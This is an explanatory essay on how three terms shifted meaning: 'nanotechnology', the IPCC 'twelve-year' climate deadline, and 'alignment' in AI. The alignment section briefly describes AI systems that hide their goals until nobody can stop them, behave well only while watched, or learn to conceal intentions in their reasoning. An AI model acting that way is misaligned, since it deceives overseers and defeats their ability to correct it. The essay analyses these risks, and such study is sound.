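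### The study that Congress ordered

The *21st Century Nanotechnology Research and Development Act* became law on December 3, 2003, and authorized about $3.7 billion over four years. Congress also ordered the National Research Council to study the technical feasibility of "molecular self-assembly" for making materials and devices.

Self-assembly, in which molecules in a solution come together by themselves, is different from an assembler. Scientists already knew that self-assembly worked. In his 1981 paper, Drexler had cited the ribosome, whose more than 50 proteins can assemble themselves in a test tube. Congress had therefore asked whether self-assembly was possible 22 years after Drexler had used it as an established fact.

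One trade newsletter first attributed the wording to politicians confusing the two terms, according to the Foresight Institute's *TNT Weekly deletion of MNT study from nano bill is a farce*. Others thought it was deliberate. The science writer Philip Ball, quoted in Nanotechnology Now (2003), believed the bill was designed to avoid Drexler's version of nanotechnology entirely. The best evidence for this comes from Mark Modzelewski of the NanoBusiness Alliance, an industry group that had backed the bill. In a column reproduced in the Foresight Institute's *NanoBusiness Alliance spokesman attacks MNT*, he said that "we already know what the bill asks for is possible". He doubted that the study would look at molecular manufacturing, "knowing the parties influencing the study". The Foresight Institute had an interest in the story, but Modzelewski opposed Drexler and had no reason to help him.

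In the act, Congress also ordered a study of responsible development, which was to consider self-replicating machines and their release into nature. Congress thus asked how to guard against these machines without directly asking whether anyone could build them.

The choice of words mattered less than either side expected. The National Academies' *A Matter of Size* (2006) considered molecular manufacturing as well as self-assembly. It concluded that nobody could yet reliably predict how fast, accurate or efficient such systems might become. It was more cautious than Drexler but less dismissive than Smalley, and it favored funding experiments that could connect the theory to real systems.

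By then Drexler himself had tried to dispel fears of gray goo. In June 2004 he and Chris Phoenix published *Safe exponential manufacturing*, which describes factories that need no free self-replicators. The machinery need not be able to move about, live on natural resources or mutate. They thought anything resembling a dangerous replicator should be banned, and that new weapons were a more serious concern. In its press release, *Nanotechnology pioneer slays 'grey goo' myths* (2004), the publisher announced that Drexler "admits" that self-replicating machines are not vital. The word "admits" suggests a retreat, but he had already described this kind of factory in *Nanosystems*. A week later, in *You have been 'grey gooed'*, Drexler (2004) restated the point as one about engineering, that systems without self-replication are simpler and more efficient. He also complained that gray goo had diverted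 attention from serious questions, including competition between countries.

### Was the word captured?

Drexler's supporters believed that scientists and officials had used the excitement about his idea to raise money for other work. The New Atlantis (2004) argued that lawmakers who praised nanotechnology were thinking of molecular manufacturing, not of stain-free "nano-pants". The House debate of May 2003 partly supports this. Ralph Hall of Texas spoke of an age when people could fashion materials atom by atom, and other members promised a new industrial revolution.

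But in the same debate, printed in the Congressional Record's *Nanotechnology Research and Development Act of 2003* (2003), Jerry Costello of Illinois said in a statement that nanotechnology was a "catch-all" and gave stain-resistant pants and sunscreen as examples. Others listed sensors, medical devices and research centers in their own districts. At least some lawmakers knew they were paying for ordinary research, and the prospect of jobs seems to have been enough reason for them to fund it.

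The opposing view is that working scientists sensibly set aside a speculative idea. They had good reason to in 2000, because nobody could say which experiments would lead to an assembler, while catalysts and disk drives already worked. The government spent about $20.9 billion on the initiative between 2001 and 2015, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The National Nanotechnology Initiative*. It would be hard to argue that most of this money should have gone to Drexler's factory, or that Congress would have refused to fund the program if it had been called small-scale materials science.

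The scientists' view is more convincing about the money, but it does not justify the way the risk came to be overlooked. People can challenge a judgment that assemblers are impossible or very distant, as the exchange with Smalley showed, but defining nanotechnology by size involves no such judgment. Open Philanthropy, a funder that later looked into the subject, knew of arguments that Drexler's kind of nanotechnology could cause a global catastrophe, but of none for other kinds. Once most of what people call nanotechnology is of the other kinds, an official can review its risks thoroughly and never come across Drexler's warning, even if nobody has refuted it.

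Drexler responded by dropping the word "nanotechnology" and calling his goal "molecular manufacturing". This reduced the confusion, but it left everyone else with the better-known name and much of the fear attached to it.

### Magic Nano and real nanoparticles

In late March 2006 a German company, Kleinmann, began selling Magic Nano, a spray for sealing glass and ceramic surfaces. Within days dozens of people had trouble breathing after using it, six went to hospital with fluid in their lungs, and the company recalled the product. On April 6 the ETC Group, a campaign group, cited the injuries in *Nanotech Product Recall Underscores Need for Nanotech Moratorium* (2006) to renew its call for a halt to nanotechnology research in laboratories. Germany's Federal Institute for Risk Assessment (BfR) at first also referred to "sealing sprays with nano particles" in *Cause of intoxications with nano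 spray not yet fully elucidated* (2006).

Magic Nano contained no nanoparticles. A scientist at the firm that supplied the liquid said "nano" referred to the layer it left on a surface, which was about 100 nanometers thick (von Bubnoff, 2006, *Magic Nano shows industry need for standard terminology*). Tests that BfR commissioned from two laboratories found no nanoparticles either. BfR published the correction on May 26 as *Nano particles were not the cause of health problems* (2006), eight weeks after its first warning. By then it knew of more than 110 cases. The same liquid had been sold for years in a pump spray without any reported harm, so the aerosol can was a more likely cause, though BfR had not yet established exactly what went wrong.

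The name had some basis, because a film 100 nanometers thick is just within the US government's definition, which mentions thin films. But a buyer, a campaigner and at first a government agency all took "nano" to mean particles. The film also may not have formed properly. According to Semiconductor Digest's *Study shows no nano in Magic Nano*, the cans contained mostly solvents and little of the silicon compound meant to produce it. The spray was hurting people, so the recall was right whatever "nano" meant. But the case for a moratorium depended on the word's meaning, so Magic Nano did not support it.

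Real nanoparticles could still be harmful, and some officials had said so early on. In the House debate, Hall contrasted worries that belonged to "science fiction" with "very real issues" about the effects of tiny particles on health and the environment. In July 2004 the Royal Society and the Royal Academy of Engineering told the British government that they saw no evidence that self-replicating machines were a realistic prospect in the foreseeable future. They recommended that regulators treat nanoparticles as new substances, even when the same chemical was already used in larger pieces, and that industry avoid releasing them into the environment until more was known.

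Such research received little money at first. Of the $464 million for the US initiative in 2001, $17 million went to social implications and education combined. The 2003 act authorized about $25 million over four years for the Environmental Protection Agency, less than 1% of its total, though other agencies could also pay for safety studies.

The definition by size was useful here because it gave toxicologists a class of materials to test. In 2008 Craig Poland and colleagues at the University of Edinburgh injected carbon nanotubes, extremely thin cylinders of carbon, into the abdomens of mice. Long, straight nanotubes caused inflammation and scarring like that from asbestos, while short or tangled ones did not. The experiment did not show that people would inhale enough nanotubes to become ill. But in 2013 the US National Institute for Occupational Safety and Health, drawing on a larger body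 of animal studies, recommended limiting carbon nanotubes and nanofibers in workplace air to one microgram per cubic meter.

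## How a 2018 climate report became a twelve-year deadline

On October 8, 2018, American and British news outlets reported that the world had about twelve years to prevent a climate catastrophe. They were covering a new report by the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that reviews climate research for governments. The twelve years came from the year 2030, which appears in the report, but not as a deadline for preventing catastrophe. This distortion was in print within a day, whereas "nanotechnology" took about two decades to change its meaning.

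### What the IPCC found

In the Paris Agreement of 2015, governments promised to keep global warming well below 2°C above pre-industrial levels and to try to limit it to 1.5°C. They then asked the IPCC what difference the lower limit would make and how the world could meet it. *Global Warming of 1.5 ºC* (Allen, Babiker and colleagues, 2018) summarized the answer for policymakers. It estimated that people had already warmed the planet by about 1°C and that, at the current rate, warming was likely to reach 1.5°C between 2030 and 2052.

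*Global Warming of 1.5°C*, the IPCC's 2018 report, projected that the risks at 1.5°C would be higher than those at the time but lower than those at 2°C. Coral reefs would shrink by a further 70 to 90% at 1.5°C and by more than 99% at 2°C. The Arctic Ocean would be free of sea ice in summer about once a century at 1.5°C and at least once a decade at 2°C. The ice sheets of Greenland and Antarctica might become unstable at around 1.5 to 2°C, which could raise sea level by several meters over hundreds or thousands of years. The report's summary gives no temperature at which a tolerable climate becomes catastrophic.

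The year 2030 also appears in the part about emissions. Allen and colleagues compared many computer-modeled scenarios and picked out those with "no or limited overshoot", in which warming exceeds 1.5°C by less than 0.1°C, if at all. In these scenarios, carbon dioxide emissions fall by about 45% from their 2010 level by 2030 and reach net zero around 2050, when people remove as much carbon dioxide from the air as they emit. In the middle half of these scenarios, emissions fall by 40 to 60% by 2030 and reach net zero between 2045 and 2055.

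Both figures apply only if the goal is to limit warming to 1.5°C with little or no overshoot. In most scenarios that stay below 2°C, emissions fall by only about 25% by 2030 and reach net zero around 2070.

### The carbon budget and the subtraction

How much carbon dioxide warms the planet depends mainly on the total that people have ever emitted. For any temperature limit, there is therefore a remaining "carbon budget", the amount they can still emit. Allen and colleagues estimated it from the end of 2017, when the world was emitting about 42 billion tonnes a year. They gave four figures, because the budget depends on how good a chance of success one wants and on how one measures the planet's temperature. One measure uses air temperature everywhere, and the other uses water temperature at sea, which has risen a little less. Dividing each budget by 42 shows how long it would last if emissions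 stayed constant:

| Temperature measure | Chance of staying below 1.5°C | Remaining budget (billion tonnes) | Years at 42 a year | Runs out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Air everywhere | 50% | 580 | 13.8 | late 2031 |
| Air everywhere | 66% | 420 | 10.0 | end of 2027 |
| Air on land, water at sea | 50% | 770 | 18.3 | spring 2036 |
| Air on land, water at sea | 66% | 570 | 13.6 | mid-2031 |

Two of the dates are close to 2030, but the four span more than eight years, and the budgets are very uncertain. Uncertainty about how strongly the climate responds to emissions could raise or lower them by 400 billion tonnes, or about nine and a half years of emissions. In the first row, the chance of staying below 1.5°C drops under 50% in late 2031, but nothing sudden happens when that budget, or any of the others, runs out.

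The dates also change if emissions do. Suppose that emissions had started falling at the end of 2017, in a straight line from 42 billion tonnes a year to zero over *T* years. The total would be half of what constant emissions produce, so the budget in the first row gives:

½ × 42 × *T* = 580, so *T* ≈ 27.6 years

The same budget would then last until 2045. At the start of 2030, partway through the decline, emissions would be 12/27.6, or 43%, below where they started. That is close to the report's 45%, although the report's figure is relative to 2010.

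The "twelve years" are the years from 2018 to 2030. In the report, 2030 is both the earliest likely date for 1.5°C of warming and the year given for the 45% cut in emissions, and it is not clear which one people had in mind. *Why setting a climate deadline is dangerous* (Asayama, Bellamy and colleagues, 2019) traces the slogan to the first, while other accounts trace it to the second.

### From the press release to the banners

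In its press release, the IPCC (2018) said that limiting warming to 1.5°C would require cutting emissions by about 45% by 2030. The release mentioned the condition about overshoot only later in the text, and it left out the range of 40 to 60%, the carbon budgets and the dates 2030 to 2052. But it set no deadline. One of the scientists it quoted said that "every extra bit of warming matters", which is close to the opposite of a deadline. Another, Debra Roberts, called the next few years "probably the most important in our history".

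The bigger change came in the headlines. A Guardian headline cited by Asayama and colleagues was "We have 12 years to limit climate change catastrophe, warns UN". *UN gives 12-year deadline to crush climate change* (2018), on the science news site SciDev.Net, presented the number as an official deadline. These headlines replaced the 1.5°C goal with "catastrophe" or "climate change". A reader would conclude that catastrophe is avoidable until 2030 and unavoidable afterwards, but the IPCC had found neither.

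The deadline varied between news outlets. A CNN story ran on the CBS News website as *Planet Has Only Until 2030 To Stem Catastrophic Climate Change, Experts Warn*. *'Life-or-death' warning* (Miller, Croft and Mackintosh, 2018) appeared on a Tucson news site the same day with the same opening, but the deadline in its headline was "just 11 years". Another outlet used "barely 10 years", according to a press round-up by Carbon Brief, a climate news site. CNN reported that warming would reach 1.5°C "by as early as 2030", which is the early end of the IPCC's range, and left out the late end.

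Scientists who later reviewed the CNN story for the fact-checking site Science Feedback nevertheless found no errors in how it conveyed the report (*CNN accurately covers latest IPCC report*, 2019). That seems a little generous, because the story left out the 2052 date. But their review suggests that people who read the whole article were fairly well informed, and that the headline caused most of the misunderstanding.

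In January 2019, Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez, a newly elected Democratic congresswoman from New York, said in an interview that "the world is going to end in 12 years" if people did not address climate change. CNN's *Fact-checking Trump, AOC climate claims* (2019) examined the remark. The report's date was the year by which emissions should nearly halve. The day after the interview, she tweeted that "The UN says we've got 12 years left to fix it", and pointed to articles in Vox and the Guardian. The conservative site The Stream reproduced the tweets to argue that she was only repeating what the media had told her, and the evidence supports this. In May, according to the Washington Free Beacon, another conservative outlet, she tweeted that nobody with any social intelligence would take the line about the world ending literally.

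Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez used the distorted version, but her formal proposal was much more accurate. The Green New Deal resolution, which she and Senator Ed Markey introduced in February 2019, called for cutting global emissions by 40 to 60% from 2010 levels by 2030 and reaching net zero by 2050, to keep warming below 1.5°C. Its only error was applying these figures to all greenhouse gases, when the IPCC had given them for carbon dioxide.

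By then young people were leaving school to demonstrate, often behind banners that read "12 years to save the Earth". The World Resources Institute's *We Have Less Time than You Think to Jump-start Climate Action* credited the strikers with pressing politicians but argued that twelve years was too long. It put the true figure at "just one", because emissions had to peak almost at once. That is a better reading of the emissions path, but it still replaces one deadline with another.

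### Myles Allen's objection

Several scientists tried to correct the slogan early on. In Axios' *Climate scientists refute 12-year deadline to curb global warming* (2019), Kate Marvel of NASA said that climate change is not a cliff but "a slope we slide down". Her colleague Gavin Schmidt said that nothing special happens when the carbon budget runs out, and that the costs of emissions keep rising. Katharine Hayhoe of Texas Tech University feared that twelve years would sound like plenty of time. But Marvel also said Ocasio-Cortez was right that the next decade is important.

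The fullest objection came from Myles Allen, an Oxford physicist and the summary's first-listed author. He had spent several days in October 2018 explaining to government delegates what they could and could not say about how close the world was to 1.5°C. Six months later, in *Why protesters should be wary of ‘12 years to climate breakdown’ rhetoric*, Allen (2019) rejected two possible meanings of the slogan.

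If it means that disaster arrives in 2030, the date is probably too early and the event is wrong. Warming had just passed 1°C and was rising by a little over 0.2°C per decade, which points to 1.5°C around 2040. It could come by 2030 if warming was already 1.2°C and rising by 0.25°C per decade:

(1.5 − 1.2) ÷ 0.25 = 1.2 decades, or 12 years

But even then, the world would be only about a quarter of a degree warmer than in 2018. Allen doubted that this would feel like Armageddon to most of the teenagers on strike, and asked what they would think when it didn't.

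The deadline is also wrong if it means that people have twelve years to act, because the scenarios that reach the 2030 figure require cuts to start immediately. Even those scenarios give only a one-in-two to two-in-three chance of staying below 1.5°C. Further cuts would still be useful if the target were missed.

Allen supported the strikes and wanted to give the strikers a better argument. Each year without cuts adds about 40 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide that somebody may later have to remove from the air. At £200 a tonne, removing it would cost £8 trillion for each year of emissions, roughly what the world was spending on energy annually. This argument becomes stronger every year and doesn't depend on a deadline, though it is harder to turn into a slogan. He also explained that scientists hesitate to correct activists because people who dismiss climate change altogether seize on whatever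 the scientists say.

Fox News' *Democrats claim world will end in 12 years, scientists disagree* supports his claim. It paired the twelve-year line with a comment from a scientist named Spencer that warming was so slow that "virtually no one would feel the change in their lifetime". Allen and colleagues had expressed high confidence that warming was already affecting people and nature, so the comment presented to readers as a correction was also a distortion.

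### How far the deadline moved anyone

Boykoff and Pearman (2019), in *Now or Never*, studied how news coverage of the report shaped deadlines for climate action. Asayama and colleagues looked further back and found that scientists had contributed to the idea of a deadline. In 1992, governments had agreed to prevent "dangerous" interference with the climate. Over the next decades, researchers and officials expressed this danger first as a temperature limit, then as a carbon budget and finally as the time left before the limit was reached. Universities and institutes put countdown clocks on their websites, which most people could understand more easily than temperatures or gigatonnes.

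The deadline's defenders can point to the political action that followed. Even Asayama and colleagues, who oppose the deadline, write that the headlines "sparked widespread calls" for radical action, including the school strikes, the Green New Deal, the civil disobedience of the British group Extinction Rebellion and the UK parliament's declaration of a climate emergency in May 2019. The climate researcher Scott Archer-Nicholls told Physics World that Extinction Rebellion had spread a lot of alarmist misinformation, but he also thought it had done more to shift the debate in two weeks than any official discussions he had seen in ten years.

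This shows that a great deal of activity accompanied the deadline, but not that the deadline caused it. Greta Thunberg began her school strike in August 2018, two months before the report. *A Review of Media Coverage of Climate Change and Global Warming* (2019), by MeCCO, a media observatory at the University of Colorado, found that worldwide coverage in 2019 peaked in September, almost a year after the headlines and in the month of the largest strikes. It is unclear whether an accurate message that emissions had to start falling immediately would have drawn as many protesters.

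The British declaration of a climate emergency had no legal force. The following month the UK changed its law to require net zero by 2050, a date that matches the IPCC's emissions path and did not come from the twelve-year slogan. An accurate account of the report would have supported that law at least as well. If the deadline had any effect, it probably made politicians more willing to act on figures they already had.

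### What happens when deadlines pass

Asayama and colleagues worried most that if people expect a disaster on a certain date and it does not come, they may stop trusting climate scientists. They also thought that politicians who face a deadline may find ways to postpone it, such as redefining the budget so that temperatures may exceed 1.5°C for a while and come down later, or reflecting sunlight away from the earth, which could hold the temperature steady while emissions continue. They wanted the IPCC to challenge the slogan openly, and complained that it and most climate scientists had kept silent.

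There have been enough deadlines to test the first worry. In 2017 seven prominent scientists and policymakers wrote in Nature that the world had three years to put emissions on track, and that the Paris goals would become "almost unattainable" if emissions were still level or rising after 2020. Legal Planet's *The Danger of Climate Change Deadlines* (2020) marked the day the three years ran out. Emissions fell in 2020 because of the pandemic and then rose again. In April 2022, MacNamara and Hood's *'Now or never' to avoid climate catastrophe, warns UN* reported on the IPCC's next set of scenarios and said humanity had "less than three years" to stop emissions from rising. According to the Potsdam climate institute's *Rising planetary risks after missed decade of action*, a group of leading climate scientists had concluded by 2025 that "too little was done too late" in the past decade, but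 that the world could still stabilize the climate if emissions fell sharply within five years.

Each of these statements is defensible on its own, because a later start does require steeper cuts or more overshoot. But someone who saw only the headlines heard in 2017, 2018, 2022 and 2025 that time was about to run out. Asayama and colleagues described a plausible way this could make people believe climate scientists less, but they did not measure it, and surveys would be needed to find out whether it has happened.

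### The dispute over "tipping points"

Researchers are having a similar argument about their own term "tipping point", which the IPCC defines as a critical threshold beyond which a system reorganizes, often abruptly or irreversibly. The usual example is a shutdown of the Atlantic currents that carry heat northward. Kopp, Gilmore and colleagues (2025), in *‘Tipping points’ confuse and can distract from urgent climate action*, argued that researchers should mostly stop grouping such changes under this name.

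The phrase "tipping point" began in studies of racial segregation, where it described the point at which white residents supposedly started leaving a neighborhood en masse. Malcolm Gladwell's bestseller *The Tipping Point* made it popular in 2000. Climate scientists adopted it from 2005, partly to convey urgency, and more than 2,200 papers now use it. Kopp and colleagues describe how its meaning has broadened. Climate scientists first used it for physical changes that are fairly abrupt, irreversible and self-reinforcing, but researchers now also apply it to electric cars, food waste and plant-based diets. The researchers broadened the phrase themselves, so a journalist who repeats the broader use is following the source. Some of the physical examples also fit the original meaning poorly. The loss of ice sheets is irreversible but takes centuries. The decline of summer Arctic sea ice, the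 first climate tipping point that scientists proposed, seems to be neither irreversible nor self-reinforcing. Researchers generally no longer regard it as a tipping point, though their reviews often still include it.

Kopp and colleagues also object that the phrase implies a precise point. A 2022 review put the threshold for a collapse of the Atlantic currents between 1.4 and 8°C of warming. In at least some climate models, the currents collapse in one run but not in another with the same emissions, so there may be no single threshold.

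The most serious confusion again involves 1.5°C. Governments negotiated that limit as a policy goal, but Kopp and colleagues found journalists and scientists writing about "the 1.5°C tipping point". They also cite a study in which many participants in the 2017 climate negotiations confused the policy goal with a tipping point. People who believe that catastrophe begins at 1.5°C may give up once warming passes it, or stop believing scientists when nothing dramatic happens.

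Tim Lenton of the University of Exeter, who did much to establish the term "tipping point" in climate science, told Grist, an environmental news outlet, that the paper misrepresented his group's efforts to define it. He worried that readers would conclude that tipping points do not exist. In his experience, the phrase helps people understand the risks. Kopp and colleagues object to the label and would prefer something like "potential surprises". They do not deny that the Atlantic currents could collapse or that this would be a disaster.

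There is little evidence on how the phrase affects the public, and it does not clearly favor either side. Bellamy (2023) found little earlier research on what people think of climate tipping points. He cites a study of 404 people who saw *The Day After Tomorrow*, a film in which the Atlantic currents shut down. The film made them more concerned about climate change but less inclined to think that an abrupt change was likely or near. Kopp and colleagues report that in Bellamy's own survey, the British public doubted society's ability to respond to tipping points more than its ability to respond to climate change in general.

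In an experiment described by Kopp and colleagues, one group received information about gradual climate change, another received information about tipping points, and a third received no climate information. The first two groups did not differ significantly in how controllable they thought climate change was, or in whether they thought action would work. This is evidence against the fear that the phrase "tipping point" makes people fatalistic, though a single exposure in a survey cannot show the effect of years of headlines. A much stronger objection to calling 1.5°C a tipping point is that researchers have found no physical threshold at that temperature, because this objection does not depend on how people react to the phrase.

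## What "alignment" has come to mean in research, industry and politics

Researchers use "alignment" to mean making an AI system pursue its intended goals, but they disagree about which systems the word covers and whose goals count. About ten years ago they used it mainly for keeping superhuman machines from acting against people. Now they and many companies also use it for making a chatbot follow instructions well. Much of this change in meaning began among researchers themselves.

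### From Wiener's warning to "AI alignment"

The worry predates the term "alignment". In *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*, the mathematician Norbert Wiener (1960) imagined a bottle factory that runs automatically for maximum output. Its owner could go bankrupt, with a huge stock of bottles nobody will buy, before he learns he should have stopped production six months earlier. Wiener also feared that a machine trained on war games might win on points but sacrifice the country's survival if the rules of the game did not match what the country wanted.

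Wiener advised making certain beforehand that a machine has been given "the purpose which we really desire". He was writing about a machine that acts so fast and so irrevocably that people lack the information to intervene before it has finished. A wrong purpose matters much less if the machine's owner can watch it and switch it off. But Wiener thought that people were already losing full control of the machines they made. After 10 to 20 hours of play and training, checkers programs could beat the people who had programmed them.

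Wiener did not call this problem alignment. In December 2014 the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, released a research plan by Nate Soares and Benja Fallenstein called "Aligning Superintelligence with Human Interests". *Our new technical research agenda overview* (MIRI, 2014) quotes their definition of superintelligent systems as smarter than the best human brains in practically every field. Soares (2015) wrote in *MIRI's New Technical Research Agenda* that the aim was to build smarter-than-human systems that are "reliably aligned with human interests". MIRI had earlier called its subject "Friendly AI", but its researchers wanted a more neutral name because that one suggested that the only difficulty was giving a machine good values. *Position* (Jha, Svarc and Bagiński, 2026), a conference paper on the term's competing meanings, dates the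 phrase "AI alignment" to about 2016.

### Christiano's narrower definition

Paul Christiano, then a researcher at OpenAI, wanted a name for one part of the problem. Christiano (2018), in *Clarifying "AI Alignment"*, wrote that an AI system A is aligned with its operator H if:

A is trying to do what H wants it to do.

Christiano calls an assistant aligned if it is trying to do what you want, even if it is mistaken about what that is. For example, an assistant that goes out to buy you apples because it believes you like them is aligned even if you actually prefer oranges. Teaching it more about your tastes would make it a better assistant without making it more aligned.

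The definition leaves out problems that other people include, such as working out what is morally right and making a system more competent. It also excludes locking a dangerous system in a secure computer, because that limits the damage from bad motives without changing them. Christiano thought many of the omitted problems were less urgent and would need quite different techniques. In an interview with AXRP (2021), a podcast about research on AI risk, he called his version "intent alignment" and said a system is misaligned if it isn't trying to do what we want.

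This makes misalignment hard to observe. Two systems may give the same wrong answer, one because it does not know the right answer and the other because it is hiding it. Only the second is misaligned in Christiano's sense. Christiano called his definition extremely imprecise, partly because nobody knows exactly what "trying" means for a machine. Trying cannot simply mean pursuing whatever the training rewarded. Evolution selected humans for having surviving descendants, yet most people do not try to have as many as possible.

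### How "alignment" became a name for product quality

GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, was trained only to predict the next piece of text. It often failed to follow instructions, but people could make it useful by giving it a pattern to continue. If someone typed a list of fruits in English and French and stopped after "Apple", GPT-3 would probably add "Pomme". *Alignment vs. Safety, part 2*, an essay by a former research director at the British government's AI institute, uses this example to explain that alignment suddenly mattered to ordinary AI researchers because the model could already do the task but did not reliably do what people asked.

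Training on human feedback largely solved this practical problem. People first write good answers to sample prompts, and the model learns to imitate them. They then rank several of the model's answers to the same prompt, and a second model learns from these rankings to give any answer a score. Finally, the first model practises on new prompts and adjusts itself to earn higher scores. In the usual version, the scores have to predict people's choices through this formula:

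probability that a person prefers answer A to answer B = 1 / (1 + e<sup>−(score of A − score of B)</sup>)

If answer A scores 2 points more than answer B, the formula predicts that people will prefer A about 88% of the time. It doesn't account for why the model gave an answer, so a model that is trying to help and one that has only learned what pleases raters could earn the same score.

In 2022 Long Ouyang and colleagues at OpenAI described the method in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*. They wrote that language models are "not aligned with their users" because they can produce text that is untruthful, toxic or "simply not helpful to the user". Raters preferred the answers of a small model trained with the method to those of the original GPT-3, which was more than 100 times larger. A company could thus improve its product more by aligning a model than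 by making it far bigger.

Ouyang and colleagues' use of "alignment" was defensible. GPT-3 had abilities it did not use for its users, which is at least close to the problem Christiano meant. They also stated plainly that they had fitted the model to the preferences of a particular group, mostly their own raters and researchers, not to human values in general.

Other researchers soon used the word more loosely. According to *Alignment vs. Safety, part 2*, many came to use it to mean "getting LLMs [large language models] to do what we want". This broader meaning also covers failures caused by a lack of knowledge. Jha and colleagues cite papers in which alignment means more accurate image captions or fewer hallucinations (false statements presented as fact). By Christiano's definition, a model that invents a citation because it lacks the relevant information is not misaligned. Wiener's condition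 usually isn't met either, since a person can ignore a chatbot's poor answer.

The wider meaning of "alignment" helped people who worried about superhuman systems. *Alignment vs. Safety, part 2* recalls that colleagues had dismissed their technical problems as nonsense, and that these problems very quickly became central to the field. But it also argues that confusion over the word nearly always makes AI look safer than it is. A developer who calls a model aligned usually means that it has behaved well so far. A reader may draw either of two conclusions that nobody has established: that the developer has checked what the model is really trying to do, or that the same training will work on a system clever enough to behave well only while people are watching.

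### "Value-aligned" as a selling point

According to *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment* (Smart, Ahmed and colleagues, 2026), companies also sell AI to governments as "value-aligned". Its main example is the European Parliament, which uses models from the AI company Anthropic to give people access to its archives. The paper reports that the Parliament chose these models because Anthropic said its training method, in which a model criticises and revises its answers according to written principles, made them value-aligned. According to the paper, nobody had independently evaluated this claim. The source is an earlier work by Kris Shrishak, who also co-wrote the paper, so this is one critic's account of the decision. The Parliament may well have had other reasons. But if it took "value-aligned" as evidence that the models complied with the law, it drew a conclusion that the training method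 could not support.

Smart and colleagues also examined what researchers themselves mean by values, reading 94 papers on value alignment published between 2016 and 2024. Of these papers, 79% neither defined nor described values, 82% used people's preferences as a stand-in, and 91% did not specify which group's values they referred to.

These figures have two weaknesses. Smart and colleagues started from four influential papers, all on training from feedback or preferences, and collected others that cited them, so the papers they found would tend to rely on preferences. The readers also disagreed fairly often. They agreed on whether a paper defined values about 75% of the time, which is not much better than chance when most papers get the same verdict. Still, the 79% would remain a majority unless the readers had misread a great many papers. A buyer who asks whose values a "value-aligned"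 product follows will often find no answer in the research behind it.

### Three concepts that can conflict

Jha and colleagues sort the uses of "alignment" into three concepts, according to what researchers want to align and what they want to align it with.

| Concept | What should be aligned | With what | A typical failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task Reliability | The measurable behavior of an AI system | Its developers' intentions | A model invents a citation |
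| Social Judiciousness | AI systems as people actually use them | An outside moral or social standard | A video feed that maximizes clicks makes its users addicted |
| Takeover Avoidance | The goals of very capable future systems | Goals that do not lead them to take control from people | A system hides its goals until nobody can stop it |

The video feed does exactly what its developers wanted, so it succeeds at Task Reliability but fails at Social Judiciousness. Reducing hallucinations creates a sharper conflict. A researcher worried about misinformation wants models to make fewer false statements, but one worried about an AI takeover may object, because a model that knows more about the world and its own situation could also be better at deceiving the people who test it. The two would then disagree about whether the same improvement had made the model more aligned or more dangerous.

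Jha and colleagues argue for this effect but have not measured it, and they list it as a question for future experiments. They accept that some measures, such as removing harmful material from training data, serve several concepts at once. Someone could also reply that the second researcher is objecting to capable models in general, since almost anything that makes a model more useful could make it better at deception.

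A clearer example is training a model to keep its written reasoning inoffensive. Users see fewer objectionable passages, but the model may learn to hide its intentions rather than drop them. The training would then remove the evidence that someone worried about an AI takeover needs.

Jha and colleagues go too far when they conclude that no single concept of alignment can include all three, and compare the conflict to calling something red all over and green all over. A drug can help the heart and damage the liver, and nobody infers that there is no such thing as health. But a doctor would not describe the drug only as "healthy", and "more aligned" is just as uninformative unless the speaker adds in what respect. The EU's AI Act, for example, refers to "alignment with human intent" without separating the concepts, so an official could order an audit for demographic bias when the real worry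 is a model that copies itself.

In *The Problem With the Word 'Alignment'*, Grietzer (2024) lists six problems that people call "the alignment problem", including making a model's reasoning intelligible and protecting people's ability to run their own lives. Grietzer thinks the single name hides disagreements about how these problems are connected. Many mainstream researchers regard more reliable models as progress on alignment, while people concerned about an AI takeover dismiss the same work as ordinary product development with a safety label. Grietzer wants both groups to explain how they think making models reliable today affects the risk of a takeover later.

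### Who benefits from a double meaning

LaCroix, Mallory and Luccioni (2026), in *Strategic Polysemy in AI Discourse*, argue that such ambiguity is useful to the people who create it. Most words have several related meanings, and this is usually harmless. They call the ambiguity strategic when speakers benefit from one meaning and can fall back on another if challenged. They coined the word "glosslighting", from "glossary" and "gaslight", for doing this with a technical term that also has an everyday meaning.

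In its familiar sense, "alignment" means moral harmony between machines and people. The technical sense is usually much narrower, such as a high score from a model of raters' preferences. A company can promise only the technical sense and let customers hear the familiar one. LaCroix and colleagues do not claim that this requires an intent to deceive. A researcher may sincerely use the narrow meaning while the public predictably hears the broad one, and the employer benefits either way. LaCroix and colleagues hold researchers responsible for foreseeable misunderstandings that plainer words could prevent.

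The incentive they describe is real, but their evidence on this particular word is thin. They give it one paragraph and do not document a company making the broad claim and then retreating to the narrow one. Ouyang and colleagues stated the narrow meaning in their paper from the start. Companies also did not invent the double meaning to sell chatbots, since MIRI was writing about aligning superhuman machines years before companies had chatbots to sell. The argument better explains why the ambiguity has lasted than how it began. Describing a model as "trained on the preferences of our raters" would be more accurate, but it would probably appeal to fewer customers.

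### Did the word ever have one meaning?

Anyone who accuses companies of misusing "alignment" has to show that it once had a proper meaning, which is difficult because early researchers defined it in different ways. Around 2016 Eliezer Yudkowsky, a cofounder of MIRI, defined AI alignment as the whole subject of how to develop advanced machine intelligence so that running it has good outcomes. Christiano's *AI alignment topics*, a note about research he wanted to fund, defined it as building AI systems that "robustly advance human interests". In his 2018 essay he recalled having also used "the alignment problem" to mean building systems that share human values, and wrote that he had no strong view about which problem should have the name.

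Some people think a broad label is useful. One reader answered Grietzer by comparing alignment with ethics, a word that covers everything from theories of moral truth to rules for allocating donated organs. Someone who says "I study ethics" has still told you something. Christiano is less comfortable with very broad definitions. He has objected that almost every AI researcher believes their work leads to good outcomes, so almost all of them could claim to work on alignment in Yudkowsky's sense. He added that people who define the field that way cannot complain when the word's meaning drifts.

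The reply is right that nobody owns the word. No organization has the authority to define alignment, and a company that says what it means by the term has broken no rule. However, the early definitions, though they covered many approaches, were all about advanced systems and mostly about catastrophe. Christiano restricted his funding to the risk that AI would do irreversible damage to society's future, and expressly excluded short-term problems. A reader of these definitions would not have expected a more polite chatbot to count as an example of alignment.

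The idea is therefore distorted when a conclusion about one meaning of "alignment" is applied to another. It can be fair to call a product "aligned" because raters prefer it, but this doesn't show that we know how to control superhuman machines, even if both uses of the word are well established.

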